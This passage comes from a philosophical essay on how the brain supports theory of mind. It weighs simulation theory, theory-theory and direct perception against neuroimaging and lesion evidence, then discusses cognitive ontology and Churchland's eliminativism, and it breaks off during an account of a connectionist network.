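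Adults also make systematic mistakes. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. They claimed responsibility for good and bad events about equally, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected even more bias.

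Simulation theorists usually answer that the process works properly but people feed it the wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this answer for cases where people assume that others know what they themselves know, since they have probably failed to adjust the inputs. But it does not explain the mistake about the beads. A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult didn't know, and a child who forgot to set aside her own knowledge would say green, but neither would say red. A simulation theorist could also suppose that spouses begin by pretending to be selfish, but would then have to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that they believe other people are selfish.

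Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who first challenged simulation theory with this argument, later withdrew part of it. They observed that people are good at predicting some things, such as what others will infer from evidence, but bad at predicting others, such as biased decisions. They proposed that simulation produces the accurate predictions and something else produces the inaccurate ones. Saxe objects that accurate predictions are not evidence of simulation, because a simplified theory also usually works, which is why people keep it.

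The mistakes are good evidence against pure simulation, but they do not refute a hybrid in which people use a theory to choose the inputs and then simulate the result. Saxe allows for this but points out that the hybrid lacks the simplicity that made simulation attractive. All of this evidence is behavioural, and simulation theorists had meanwhile found support in brain data.

### Mirror neurons and shared emotions

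In the 1990s, neuroscientists recording from the premotor cortex of macaques, an area involved in planning actions, found neurons that fired both when a monkey performed an action and when it watched someone else perform it, and called them mirror neurons. In *Mirror neurons and the simulation theory of mind-reading* (1998), Gallese and Goldman used them to argue for simulation. Neurons in this area respond to particular acts, such as grasping, holding or tearing, and a goal is what makes a movement an act. The motor system might therefore be where the brain realizes purposes and intentions. If so, a monkey whose grasping neurons fire as it watches someone reach for a nut is in a state that matches the other's purpose, as simulation requires.

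*The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* (Saxe, 2009) replied to the book in which Goldman developed this case. Saxe does not dispute that matching occurs. For example, people find it much harder to make a gesture while watching an incompatible one, which suggests that watching and acting use the same resources. But Goldman accepts that matching is not enough. The observer must also attribute a similar state to the other person on the basis of her own, and Saxe finds no evidence that mirror neurons contribute to this.

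Two experiments might seem to show that mirror neurons represent what a person intends. In one, some mirror neurons responded differently when someone reached for food to eat it than when they reached for it to put it in a container, even before the movements looked different. In the other, a screen hid the end of a reach, and the neurons fired if there was an object behind the screen but not if the experimenter was only miming. Saxe replies that the actions differed physically in both cases, so the neurons may be predicting how a movement will continue without representing the person's intention.

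Saxe proposed a test based on false belief. An actor sees an apple on a table, and then something blocks her view. The monkey watches someone remove the apple, and then sees the actor reach for it. Physically this is a reach towards an empty table, as in the mime, but the actor intends to grasp an apple. Neurons that reflect her intention should therefore fire, but Saxe predicted that mirror neurons would not.

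Evidence about emotions looks stronger because it includes the effects of brain damage. People with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, show weaker physical signs of fear and have trouble recognizing fearful faces. Damage to the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, has a similar effect on disgust. Perhaps these patients cannot recognize an emotion in others because they cannot simulate it themselves. But people with amygdala damage can still recognize fear from posture and social context, and they know which situations cause it. One of them, known as SM, recognized fearful faces normally when researchers told her to look at the eyes, so her difficulty seems to have come from where she looked.

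Goldman can concede much of this. He distinguishes automatic mirroring, which he thinks explains how people recognize simple emotions, from deliberate imagination, which he thinks explains how they attribute beliefs. Simulation theory might then be right about how people attribute beliefs to Maxi, even if mirror neurons provide no evidence about that case. But the imaginative kind of simulation would need its own neural evidence.

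### Having a belief and attributing one to yourself

Some neuroscientists found evidence for simulation in the medial prefrontal cortex. Part of this region is active both when people judge their own personality and when they judge people they know well or who are similar to them. In a related experiment by Kai Vogeley and colleagues, volunteers read stories about another person and stories about "you", such as one in which "you" leave a hotel under a blue sky and don't expect rain. The temporoparietal junction responded at least as strongly to the stories about "you" as to the stories about another person.

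Saxe objects that these studies confuse having a mental state with attributing one to oneself, a distinction she takes from the psychologist Ian Apperly. Vogeley's volunteers had no beliefs about the weather outside an imaginary hotel. They attributed such a belief to themselves, just as they attributed beliefs to the other characters. Similarly, the medial prefrontal cortex is active when people judge that they are lazy, but nobody has shown that it makes them lazy. A theory-theorist would expect this overlap, since people can apply the same concepts to themselves as to others. The same limitation applies to the recordings by Jamali and colleagues, which also used imaginary beliefs.

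Studies of brain damage distinguish more clearly between having beliefs and attributing them. Dana Samson and colleagues tested PF, the woman with damage to the left temporoparietal junction who failed their false-belief tasks, and WBA, a man with damage to the left frontal lobe. In one story, a neighbour watches someone put a passport in a pizza box, then leaves. The person replaces the passport with scissors, and the neighbour returns and looks at the closed box. WBA nearly always answered that the neighbour thought there were scissors inside. PF mostly answered pizza, judging by how the box looked. Yet both could say what was really in the box, so neither damaged region seems necessary for having a belief about it. Saxe concludes that neither region is a belief-forming mechanism that people reuse to simulate others.

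That conclusion is sound, but the patients' results fit both theories. A simulation theorist can say that WBA failed to keep his own belief out of the pretence, while a theory-theorist can say that he worked out what the neighbour believed but then could not hold back his own answer.

Saxe described a better experiment, in which researchers would lead a participant to form a particular belief on one trial and to attribute the same belief to someone else on another, and then compare the brain activity. As of 2009, nobody had done this.

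In *Beyond Simulation–Theory and Theory–Theory*, Apperly (2008) concluded more generally that neuroimaging had produced no data that discriminated between the two theories of how people attribute beliefs, and that it was uncertain whether it ever would. He attributed this to the debate itself rather than to the scanning technology. He argued that neuroscientists should use their own concepts and build models based on specific cognitive and neural processes.

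### Later tests

Seven years later, Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015) tried to separate the theories in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*. They scanned 24 students while the students chose between two colours for themselves, for a typical student of the same sex, and for a typical retiree of the opposite sex. Sometimes the colours had different names, such as green and blue, and sometimes they were two shades of the same colour. The researchers reasoned that people can use a theory to choose between green and blue, because they have a concept for each, but have to simulate when choosing between two greens, because they have little to theorize about.

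When the options were two shades of one colour, the students' predictions for another student matched their own choice almost 80% of the time. Their predictions for the retiree matched about half the time, as they would if the two choices were unrelated. Schurz and colleagues take this as a sign of simulation, but a student might instead be applying the theory that students have similar tastes.

The brain data did not settle the question either. The lower medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus were more active when participants chose for the other student than for the retiree, as the researchers expected of regions used to project one's own preferences onto similar people. But if this activity reflected simulation, the effect should have been larger for two shades of one colour, and it was not. In two regions on the right side of the brain, activity was higher when participants predicted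 the student's choice than when they made their own, and this difference was larger when the colours had different names. Other studies had linked these regions to sorting colours into categories, so the researchers inferred that participants were theorizing, and concluded that people use theory and simulation at once. They may be right, but sorting colours into categories is not the same as applying a theory of mind, and someone simulating the student would also have to recognize the colours.

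Many neuroscientists had already adopted more specific concepts, as Apperly recommended. Schurz and Perner (2015), in *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, compared nine of the resulting theories with a meta-analysis of six kinds of task. Participants in these tasks:

- read about false beliefs
- judged personality traits
- played strategic games
- watched animated shapes interact
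- judged mental states from photographs of eyes
- predicted what someone would rationally do next

For each theory, Schurz and Perner worked out which tasks should activate a region more than the control condition does. The table gives five of the results.

| Proposed function | Region | Tasks that should activate it | Tasks that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting on any mental state | Medial prefrontal cortex | All six | All six |
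| Representing beliefs and other states with propositional content | Right temporoparietal junction | All except eyes | All six |
| Inferring passing goals and desires | Temporoparietal junction, both sides | All except traits | All six |
| Shifting attention to something unattended | Right temporoparietal junction | Strategic games | All six |
| Taking another perspective | Upper part of the temporoparietal area | False beliefs and traits (no clear prediction for games) | False beliefs and traits |

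In most of the failures, a region was active during a task that should not have required its proposed function. The theories that fitted best were often the least informative. For example, the claim that people use the medial prefrontal cortex to reflect on mental states adds little to the claim that the region is involved in mentalizing.

The perspective theory in the bottom row is more specific and still fits the results, but Perner developed it, and he and Schurz already knew the results when they derived the predictions. They call their prediction about traits tentative.

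None of the nine proposals is simulation theory. One, which posits a dedicated mechanism for attributing beliefs and desires, comes from the branch of theory-theory that treats the theory as innate. The debate between theory-theory and simulation theory had largely disappeared from these proposals, as Apperly hoped, but more specific concepts had not yet produced a theory that was both informative and clearly right.

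Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex*, came closer to the experiment that Saxe had asked for, because their participants actually formed a belief. In the scanner, 28 volunteers faced a virtual person on the other side of a screen. On each trial, between three and five windows in the screen opened, each showing a cloud of red and blue dots. The other person could see through only some of the windows. Participants then said whether they had seen more red or more blue, and predicted what the other person would say. The two answers differed on 37% of trials.

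The hidden dots strongly affected what participants said for themselves. They also had a small effect on the predictions, where participants should have ignored them. In the brain, Kolling and colleagues found three main effects:

- An area around the temporoparietal junction was more active when a window opened for the participant alone.
- In the lower medial prefrontal cortex, activity rose with the strength of all the evidence, including the hidden dots, both when participants answered for themselves and when they predicted the other person's answer.
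- In part of the upper medial frontal cortex, stronger evidence from the hidden dots went with less activity when participants answered for themselves and more when they made the prediction, perhaps because they then had to suppress it.

Kolling and colleagues think participants probably kept one tally of all the dots and corrected it for what the other person had missed, rather than keeping a second tally of the dots both people saw. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because participants always answered for themselves first. The influence of the hidden dots on the prediction, and the activity that reflected them, could have been left over from that earlier answer.

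If Kolling and colleagues are right, people start from their own view and then correct it. Starting from your own view resembles simulation, but correcting it resembles using a theory, because you have to know that people cannot take account of what they have not seen. It would be just as hard to tell theory from simulation if people kept two tallies. A participant might count the shared dots as she would her own, or she might apply the rule that people report whichever colour they saw more of. The experiment bears on whether people keep one tally or two, which is a more precise question than whether they theorize or simulate, and brain data have some chance of answering it.

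### Seeing what someone feels

The philosopher Gallagher thinks both theories wrongly assume that other people's minds are hidden, so that understanding someone always requires an inference. He also objects that they treat the person who understands as a spectator. The false-belief test has the same bias, since the child watches Maxi but never interacts with him. Gallagher points out that even the youngest children tested, who give the wrong answer, interact with the experimenter and tend to understand what she wants them to do.

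Gallagher thinks we directly perceive much of what we understand about others, such as joy in a laugh or shame in a blush. If someone near a locked door reaches for keys, we know what he intends as much from the door and the keys as from anything we suppose about his mind. Infants begin to follow another person's gaze at about nine months, and at 18 months a child who sees an adult struggling with a toy will pick it up and show how it works. Gallagher argues that these abilities need neither a theory nor a simulation, and that adults continue to rely on them.

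Gallagher also proposes that mirror neurons are part of how we perceive actions, rather than a way of simulating them. Simulation theorists originally defined simulation as using a model and pretending that one's own states are another person's. Mirror neurons respond automatically, so the observer does not use them as a model. They also respond in the same way whoever acts, so they do not distinguish self from other, as pretence requires. Goldman has defended a weaker definition, on which the observer's state only has to match the other person's. Gallagher replies that understanding does not depend on a match. If you watch someone happily pick up an insect, you may feel disgust and still see that the other person is enjoying it.

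Direct perception helps much less in Maxi's case, because nothing in his face or posture shows where he thinks the chocolate is. Gallagher allows that people theorize or simulate when someone's behaviour is puzzling, as when a cashier dances on the counter, but he considers such cases rare. Bohl and van den Bos reply that Gallagher and his allies concentrate on honest and cooperative encounters. People who are competing or quarrelling often try to work out what the other side is thinking, and some thoughts never show. Bohl and van den Bos suggest that fast, automatic processes usually operate together with slower, more flexible ones, and that Gallagher mainly describes the fast processes while the two older theories mainly describe the slower ones.

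### Does direct perception compete with the other theories?

Mitchell Herschbach and Shannon Spaulding have defended the older theories, theory-theory and simulation theory, by distinguishing a person's experience from the mechanisms behind it. Gallagher's claim that we simply see what others feel describes a person's experience, while the two theories describe subpersonal mechanisms that people do not usually notice. Seeing a room also feels immediate, although the visual system carries out elaborate computations. Spaulding gives a similar answer to José Luis Bermúdez, who argued that working out what several people believe takes too much computation to explain how quickly we respond to one another.

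One answer to this defence is based on what it takes to have the concept of belief. Someone who has it understands that beliefs can be false and that people can disagree, and can revise a judgement about what Maxi believes when given a reason to. Some philosophers define the personal level as the level at which we explain what people think and do by their reasons. By that definition, applying the concept of belief is something a person does, so a theory about how we apply it cannot be purely subpersonal.

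Other philosophers call any part of a person subpersonal, which leaves room for an unconscious mechanism that attributes beliefs. But the comparison with vision is weak, because the visual system deals with a narrow range of information, whereas almost anything you know could bear on what Maxi believes. That makes it harder to see how the mechanism could be fast. Defenders could reply that a mechanism has the concept of belief as long as it tracks beliefs reliably, even if it can do little else. But it would then be hard to say how such a mechanism differs from the simple understanding that Gallagher finds in infants.

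Herschbach and Spaulding are right that the experience of seeing someone's anger does not rule out an unconscious inference, but it does not follow that there is one. Gallagher goes beyond describing experience and denies that any extra step of inference or simulation takes place, even at the subpersonal level. To that extent the three positions compete, and brain data could in principle count against any of them.

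### Which predictions differ

Most of the findings so far are compatible with theory-theory, simulation theory and Gallagher's account. Activity in the mentalizing network when people think about beliefs could come from applying a theory or from simulating another person's thinking. Gallagher can accept this activity too, because the experiments ask people to watch or read about someone rather than interact with them. Theory-theory and simulation theory both allow the same regions to respond when people attribute beliefs to themselves and to others. Mirror neurons should fire at the sight of an action whether they simulate it or help the observer perceive it.

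Goldman's version of simulation theory makes a distinctive prediction about decisions. If the child predicts what Maxi will do by using her own decision process, her brain activity should resemble what happens when she makes the same choice for herself, and disrupting that process should impair both her predictions and her own choices. Pure theory-theory requires neither result, since it allows for someone who makes poor decisions but predicts other people's well. A hybrid theory makes the same prediction as Goldman's, but only for cases where people simulate, so its supporters would have to say in advance which cases those are.

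The same test would be hard to run for belief. Researchers would need someone who had lost the ability to form beliefs, and that person could not follow the story about Maxi.

Gallagher's position is the hardest to test with a scanner. He predicts that in ordinary interaction the brain does not first perceive what someone does and then work out what they intend in a separate step. To test this, researchers would have to distinguish perception that already includes the intention from perception followed by a very fast inference, and do so while two people interact.

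## Is theory of mind a single function that the brain could contain?

"Theory of mind" might be a name for several abilities with little in common, or for ordinary attention and memory applied to people. Theory-theorists and simulation theorists disagree about how people attribute beliefs, but they generally agree that there is one capacity to explain. Neuroscientists who look for theory of mind in the brain usually assume the same.

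### From an everyday word to a brain map

In 2014 Jolien Francken and Marc Slors described how everyday concepts enter neuroscience, an account that Dewhurst discusses in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*. Researchers replace the everyday concept with a narrower scientific one, choose a task to measure it, record brain activity during the task, and then describe the result in the everyday terms they started with. For belief, the steps are roughly these:

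1. In everyday life, people explain what others do by what they believe, whether the beliefs are true or false.
2. Psychologists narrow this to false-belief understanding, because true beliefs make a poor test.
3. They measure it with a task, such as reading a story about a mistaken character and answering a question.
4. Neuroscientists subtract the activity during a control task. In an example from the Cognitive Atlas (2016), an online database of psychological tasks, an artist paints a river lined with trees in 1856, and in 1913 bushes replace the trees. Participants have to say whether the painting shows bushes.
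5. The subtraction picks out several regions, including the right temporoparietal junction.
6. Researchers say what the regions are for. Saxe writes that they "selectively and specifically underlie" the mechanism people use to reason about another person's mind.

The scans measured a difference between reading about mistaken people and reading about outdated pictures. Small changes in meaning at each step extended the conclusion to reasoning about minds in general. Understanding beliefs also includes knowing that people have reasons for them and can change them in an argument, and the stories don't test whether readers know either of these things.

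The task also requires abilities that have nothing to do with belief. Saxe, Schulz and Jiang (2006), in *Reading minds versus following rules*, note that participants have to choose between competing answers and hold back the obvious one. The task might measure only this kind of self-control. Or children might need self-control to develop a theory of mind that adults can use without it, or adults might need both self-control and theory of mind to do the task.

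The brain activity that remains after the subtraction can still be interpreted in more than one way. In *Reframing Social Cognition*, Deschrijver and Palmer (2021) distinguish representing what someone thinks from detecting how well it matches your own view. A false-belief story can involve both, and Deschrijver and Palmer reinterpret 51 imaging studies as evidence about detecting the mismatch. If they are right, the map of brain activity is accurate, but the function assigned to that activity is wrong.

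Changes of meaning like these matter when people use the results outside the laboratory. Francken and Slors (2018), in *Neuroscience and everyday life*, give the example of lie detection, where neuroscientists and courts mean considerably different things by "lying". A volunteer in an experiment who gives a false answer because the experimenter asked for one isn't deceiving anybody.

Researchers have to narrow a concept to measure it, so narrowing is not in itself a mistake. They can broaden the conclusion if different tasks give the same result, as theory-of-mind tasks largely do. Koster-Hale and Saxe point out that this agreement is unusual, since many higher-level abilities produce small patterns of activity that vary from task to task. Saxe adds that the first researchers had few preconceptions about where in the brain to look or which tasks to use, conditions in which imaging tends to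 give many false results. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the tasks have something in common, but that could be something other than attributing mental states.

### What the tests require

Schaafsma, Pfaff and colleagues (2015), in *Deconstructing and reconstructing theory of mind*, argue that researchers use the term vaguely and measure it in too many different ways. Their main complaint is that Premack and Woodruff's original definition does not indicate which simpler processes are involved. Neuroscientists know much more about simpler processes, so they struggle to interpret scans of theory of mind. Schaafsma and colleagues propose a remedy in two stages:

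- Deconstruction: researchers break theory of mind down into a comprehensive set of basic processes. In Maxi's case, these might include noticing what he saw, remembering it, and keeping his version of the kitchen separate from the real one.
- Reconstruction: they recombine these processes into a concept of theory of mind that they can study scientifically.

The proposal resembles Apperly's advice to build models from specific processes. It also fits Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez's 1993 remark that the brain has no area for the tennis forehand. Forehands are real, but players produce them by combining many simpler operations. Theory of mind could likewise be real without being a single function in the brain. The hard part is choosing the components, because a component such as "keeping Maxi's version separate" may be as vague as the concept it is meant to replace.

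Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, examined the tests themselves. They found that most of the classic ones do not require people to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require them to represent any mental state at all. As *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* explains, they set two criteria for a proper test:

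- Mentalizing: the person has to attribute a mental state to someone else.
- Non-merging: the person has to keep that state distinct from their own.

False-belief tests meet both criteria, and so do the Strange Stories, in which people interpret indirect remarks. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* names two well-known tests that do not, one in which people judge mental states from photographs of eyes and one in which they watch animated shapes. Quesque and Rossetti argue that people can do both by recognizing and categorizing what they see, without representing anyone's point of view.

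Schurz and Perner's meta-analysis included both of these failed tests among its six kinds of task, and the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction were active in all six. Either these regions do something more general than represent mental states, or people think about minds even when a test does not require it. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since false-belief stories engaged the network even when participants only had to look out for a particular word. Quesque and Rossetti analysed what the tests require, which cannot show what people do while taking them.

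Researchers use so many tests of theory of mind that their results are hard to combine. One meta-analysis of theory of mind in people with social anxiety covered 18 studies that used 13 different tasks. According to *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, people's scores on different tests also correlate poorly. If all the tests measured one ability, people who did well on one should tend to do well on the others.

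Unreliable tests could also produce weak correlations. The Hinting Task asks what a speaker means by a hint. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* reports that the task's items had an internal consistency of only 0.55 (1 would be perfect) in people without a diagnosis. The task meets both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria, so a test that is valid in principle can still be unreliable.

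### Beliefs or attention?

The false-belief test survives this criticism, but the brain region it identifies may have another function. The right temporoparietal junction becomes active when something unexpected makes people shift their attention, and damage to it often leaves patients unaware of things on their left.

In 2008 Mitchell compared the two uses of the right temporoparietal junction in the same people. They read false-belief stories and did an attention task in which an arrow points to the side where a target will usually appear. When the target appears on the other side, people have to redirect their attention. The two tasks activated overlapping areas, so Mitchell denies that the junction is specific to mentalizing. Perhaps it responds to Maxi's story because readers have to shift their attention from where the chocolate is to where he thinks it is.

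Schurz and Perner point out a difficulty with this explanation. Someone who reads about an outdated photograph has to make the same kind of shift, so the activity the shift causes should cancel out in the subtraction. Yet the region shows a difference.

Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, questioned whether the overlap was real. Large voxels can merge neighbouring regions, so the team scanned 21 adults using voxels about one-fourteenth the volume of Mitchell's. Activity in the attention task peaked 6 to 10 mm above the peak for beliefs, a gap that Mitchell's scans could hardly have detected. Only 2% of the voxels active in either task were active in both.

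That percentage understates the overlap. The attention region had only 16 voxels, compared with 320 for beliefs, so the figure could not have exceeded 5%. The seven shared voxels made up almost half of the attention region. Scholz and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by adjusting their statistical thresholds until the two regions were about the same size. The overlap was then 5%, out of a possible maximum of almost 90%. They did replicate Mitchell's finding that the region for each task also responded, on average, to the other task, but they suspect this was signal spilling over from the neighbouring region.

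Later studies suggest that each side was right about part of the area. *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* describes a meta-analysis by Krall and colleagues in which the front part seemed to be involved in both attention and mentalizing, and the back part only in mentalizing. In *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016) scanned people during five tasks and used a statistical method to separate the area into components from the data alone. One component on the right was active in all five tasks. Others were specific to redirecting attention, noticing rare targets, or attributing beliefs. So whether the right temporoparietal junction is specific to mentalizing depends on which part of it is meant. Even the component for beliefs has been shown to be specific only relative to the other tasks in the experiment.

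### One function in many regions, many functions in one

This dispute illustrates a general problem with cognitive ontology, the list of mental functions that a science of the mind assumes exist. Price and Friston introduced the term in 2005. They wanted a list in which, in a phrase Dewhurst quotes, "structures predict functions and functions predict structures". Theory of mind meets neither condition, because mentalizing engages several regions and at least one of them is also active during attention and memory tasks. Dewhurst compares three proposals for revising the list.

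Price and Friston look for one description that covers everything a region does. For example, part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is active when people read words, categorize animals, or process information from sight or touch. Price and Friston would call its function "sensorimotor integration". Critics object that this label is too broad to explain anything. A similar label for the temporoparietal junction, such as "updating expectations", might cover both false beliefs and misleading arrows, but it would not explain why one part of the area responds more to beliefs.

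Russell Poldrack uses large collections of brain data to decide which mental functions to keep, and started the Cognitive Atlas for this purpose. In 2010 Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues tested five terms against published imaging results: cognitive control, working memory, response selection, response inhibition and task switching. Response selection had a distinct pattern of activity. The researchers could not tell cognitive control, working memory and response inhibition apart, so they suggested that the three might be one function, although the data were noisy. The results for task switching were unclear.

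Researchers could use the same method to test whether attributing beliefs differs from attributing desires or redirecting attention. But the analysis would use the labels that each experiment's authors chose. The Cognitive Atlas, for example, already describes the contrast between false beliefs and photographs as one that researchers use to isolate theory of mind.

Michael Anderson gives each brain region a "personality", a profile of how much it contributes to many kinds of task, instead of a single function. An area in the left parietal lobe, for instance, is most active in tasks that involve inhibition and somewhat less active in tasks that involve vision or motor learning. A profile suits the temporoparietal junction better than a single label because it can include both beliefs and attention. However, a profile records when a region is active without explaining what it does, and its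 categories are still the traditional ones. Anderson hopes that statistical methods will uncover more basic dimensions, which may not correspond to anything in everyday psychology.

Of these methods, Poldrack's is the most useful for deciding whether to merge or separate two functions that already have names, and Anderson's is the most useful for predicting when a region will be active. Both are meant to give each region its own description, as is Price and Friston's. In *Cognitive Ontology*, Khalidi (2023) doubts that functions and brain structures will ever match completely, and argues that some psychological functions may not be identifiable with neural activity at all. A revised list of functions would not necessarily threaten everyday talk about beliefs, because such talk may never have been about brain regions.

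### Three problems in a circle

All three proposals use facts about the brain to correct the list of functions. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that these facts cannot correct the list on their own, because researchers need some idea of the functions before they can interpret the brain. They identify three problems.

The operationalization problem is how to know that a task measures the capacity researchers want to study. For example, psychologists measure response inhibition by telling people to press a key unless a stop signal appears. They also use the Simon task, in which people may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. These tasks may not measure the same capacity, since the Simon task could also test decision making. Theory-of-mind tests raise the same doubt. Researchers could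 try to resolve it by checking whether two tasks engage the same brain mechanism. In a 2009 study that did this for memory, memorizing a list of words and recalling a childhood experience activated partly different regions.

But deciding whether two mechanisms are the same raises the abstraction problem. No two mechanisms are identical in every detail, so researchers have to decide which differences to ignore. Lodestones and electromagnets both attract iron but become magnetic in different ways, so one could count them as one kind of thing or two. Similarly, two patches of cortex 9 mm apart could be two mechanisms or parts of one. Francken and colleagues answer that the right grouping depends on what one wants to explain or predict. A surgeon might need to distinguish two patches that a psychologist can treat as one, though both groupings have to fit how the brain works.

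The boundary problem is deciding what belongs to a mechanism and what is only a background condition. An electromagnet does not work without power, but it is debatable whether the power supply is part of the magnet. The thalamus seems to regulate the cortex during mentalizing, and the right cerebellum contributes both to mentalizing and to a control task. Either could be part of the mechanism for theory of mind or only a background condition. Researchers use control conditions and studies of brain damage to exclude what is irrelevant. This is reasonable, but it judges relevance by performance on a task, so researchers still have to establish what the task measures.

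Francken and colleagues call this circle the "cycle of kinds" and deny that it is vicious, because researchers can return to the first question with better tasks and concepts. They compare it to the history of measuring temperature. People began with the feeling of heat, built instruments that roughly agreed with it, and eventually trusted the instruments over the feeling. Research on false beliefs has made some progress of this kind. Photograph stories improved on earlier controls, and a future experiment could also control for the conflict between two people's views.

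Francken (2025), in *How to build a cognitive ontology*, develops the approach into a method that starts from tasks and weighs several criteria to find the best way of organizing behaviour. The method is meant to produce more specific, context-dependent concepts. Such corrections are not guaranteed to lead to the right list, however. Francken, Slors and Craver acknowledge that a scheme in which tasks, concepts and mechanisms fit together well could still be inferior to one that nobody has considered.

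### The neuroscientist who believed in Kant

Gessell (2021), in *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, imagines a researcher with such a scheme, Hermann, who secretly accepts Immanuel Kant's eighteenth-century theory of the mind. He scans people while they think about propositions and finds brain areas for Kant's faculty of judgement, with smaller areas for different forms of judgement. His behavioural experiments support the theory too. His colleagues cannot fault his evidence, which is as good as theirs, but his categories are incompatible with their own.

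Gessell's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Neuroscientists begin with a list of mental functions and design tasks to engage them.
2. The brain responds to everything, so researchers will find activity that corresponds to the functions on any list.
3. Finding such activity is therefore not evidence that the functions are real.
4. Brain data may help to choose between two functions on a list, but not between entire lists, because researchers need a list to interpret the data.
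5. We should therefore be instrumentalists about mental categories, using whichever are most helpful for a given purpose without concluding that they exist.

Some methods find patterns in brain activity without starting from any list, and the fourth step might seem to overlook them. One 2017 study used such a method to identify four networks in hundreds of scans of people at rest. But the researchers named the networks "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual", and Gessell points out that these names came from earlier work. Gessell is more hopeful about attempts to build a new list from the evolution of behaviour, but thinks it is too early to judge them.

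One objection is that theories in every science go beyond the available data, yet scientists do not usually conclude that the things they posit are unreal. Gessell replies that psychology has repeatedly replaced its theories, and that human behaviour may fit many incompatible descriptions equally well. For example, a Chinese personality inventory includes *Ren Qing*, or relationship orientation, as part of a factor that does not reduce to other personality theories. Gessell suggests that there may be no fact about whether *Ren Qing* is real.

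A better objection is to the second step. Hermann succeeds because Gessell wrote the story that way. It is easy to find some difference in brain activity between two tasks, but much harder to find the same regions across many dissimilar tasks and then show that damage to one of them impairs the ability. Hermann's faculty of judgement could have failed such tests, as categories from real research have. Several of the theories that Schurz and Perner examined wrongly predicted which tasks would activate a region, and Lenartowicz and colleagues could not distinguish three familiar functions.

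Gessell could answer that these failures count against individual functions and leave the rest of the list intact. But if the functions on one list kept failing while those on another kept succeeding, we would have a reason to prefer the second list. Brain data can therefore help us choose between lists, although the process is slow and always requires interpretation.

The objection does not show that theory of mind belongs on the best list. Mentalizing tasks could share a need to represent beliefs or a need to detect a conflict between points of view. A belief that the participant shares involves no conflict, yet true beliefs can produce as much activity as false ones. This favours the view that the regions help to represent beliefs.

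## Does neuroscience show that beliefs and desires do not exist?

Even if some brain regions help people represent beliefs, eliminativists think that beliefs are no more real than witches. They expect neuroscientists to explain what people do without mentioning beliefs or desires. They would say that even a real boy in Maxi's position would have no belief about the chocolate.

### Churchland's case against folk psychology

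The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, made the best-known case for this view. He starts from the claim that folk psychology is a theory, which he supports by comparing it with physics. Physicists describe things with numbers, and ordinary people describe one another with propositions. Both kinds of description allow general laws:

- Physics: if *x* has a mass of *m* and a net force of *f* acts on it, then *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*.
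- Folk psychology: if *x* believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then *x* believes that *q*, barring confusion or distraction.

The first law holds for any numbers and relies on arithmetic, while the second holds for any propositions and relies on logic. Another of Churchland's laws is the familiar principle that people do what they believe will get them what they want, unless they have conflicting desires or a better plan.

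A theory can be false, and Churchland gives three reasons to suspect this one:

- It leaves too much unexplained, including mental illness, sleep, memory and the ability to catch a ball on the run. It treats learning as the storing of beliefs, but infants and animals learn without language, and forming and storing beliefs is itself a skill that someone has to learn.
- It has not improved. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. They have since given up those explanations, but they explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did.
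- It is isolated. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into a single account of human beings, and nobody can see how to fit beliefs into it.

Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. To show what might replace it, he imagines neuroscientists who describe a person's state as a solid shape in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence the person sincerely asserts would be like a shadow of that shape, carrying some information about the state but too little to reveal the laws that govern it.

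Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles as Lewis did, may think that no discovery about neurons could show that beliefs do not exist. Churchland replies that alchemists could have defended their theory in the same way. They thought that metals shine and melt because they contain a spirit called mercury. When chemists discovered atoms, an alchemist could have said that "being ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to shine, to melt when heated, and so on, whatever the metal is made of. The same kind of redefinition would save phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Churchland is right that redefining a theory's terms does not make it a good theory. But this does not show that folk psychology is a bad theory, so his case depends on the three reasons.

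The first two arguments are weak. A theory of why people act does not have to explain sleep, and Churchland himself says that such failures do not yet show folk psychology to be false. A theory might also stop changing because it is roughly right about a narrow subject, and he grants that people predict one another remarkably well. Isolation is a more serious problem, but it does not justify elimination either. Theories in physics do not refer to tables and chairs, but as Egan remarks in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, it does not follow that there are none. To show that beliefs do not exist, an eliminativist has to show that something specific folk psychology implies about them is false.

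### Beliefs in a network

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) proposed one such implication, which they call propositional modularity. This is the claim that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content, and that one can affect what a person does while another does not. For example, we can make sense of the claim that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten where his car keys were, and nothing else.

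Their other example is Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about which belief he actually used, although he had both.

To show how a memory could work without separate states, Ramsey and colleagues built a small artificial neural network:

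1. They coded sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as strings of sixteen ones and zeros. The first eight digits stood for the animal and the last eight for what it supposedly has.
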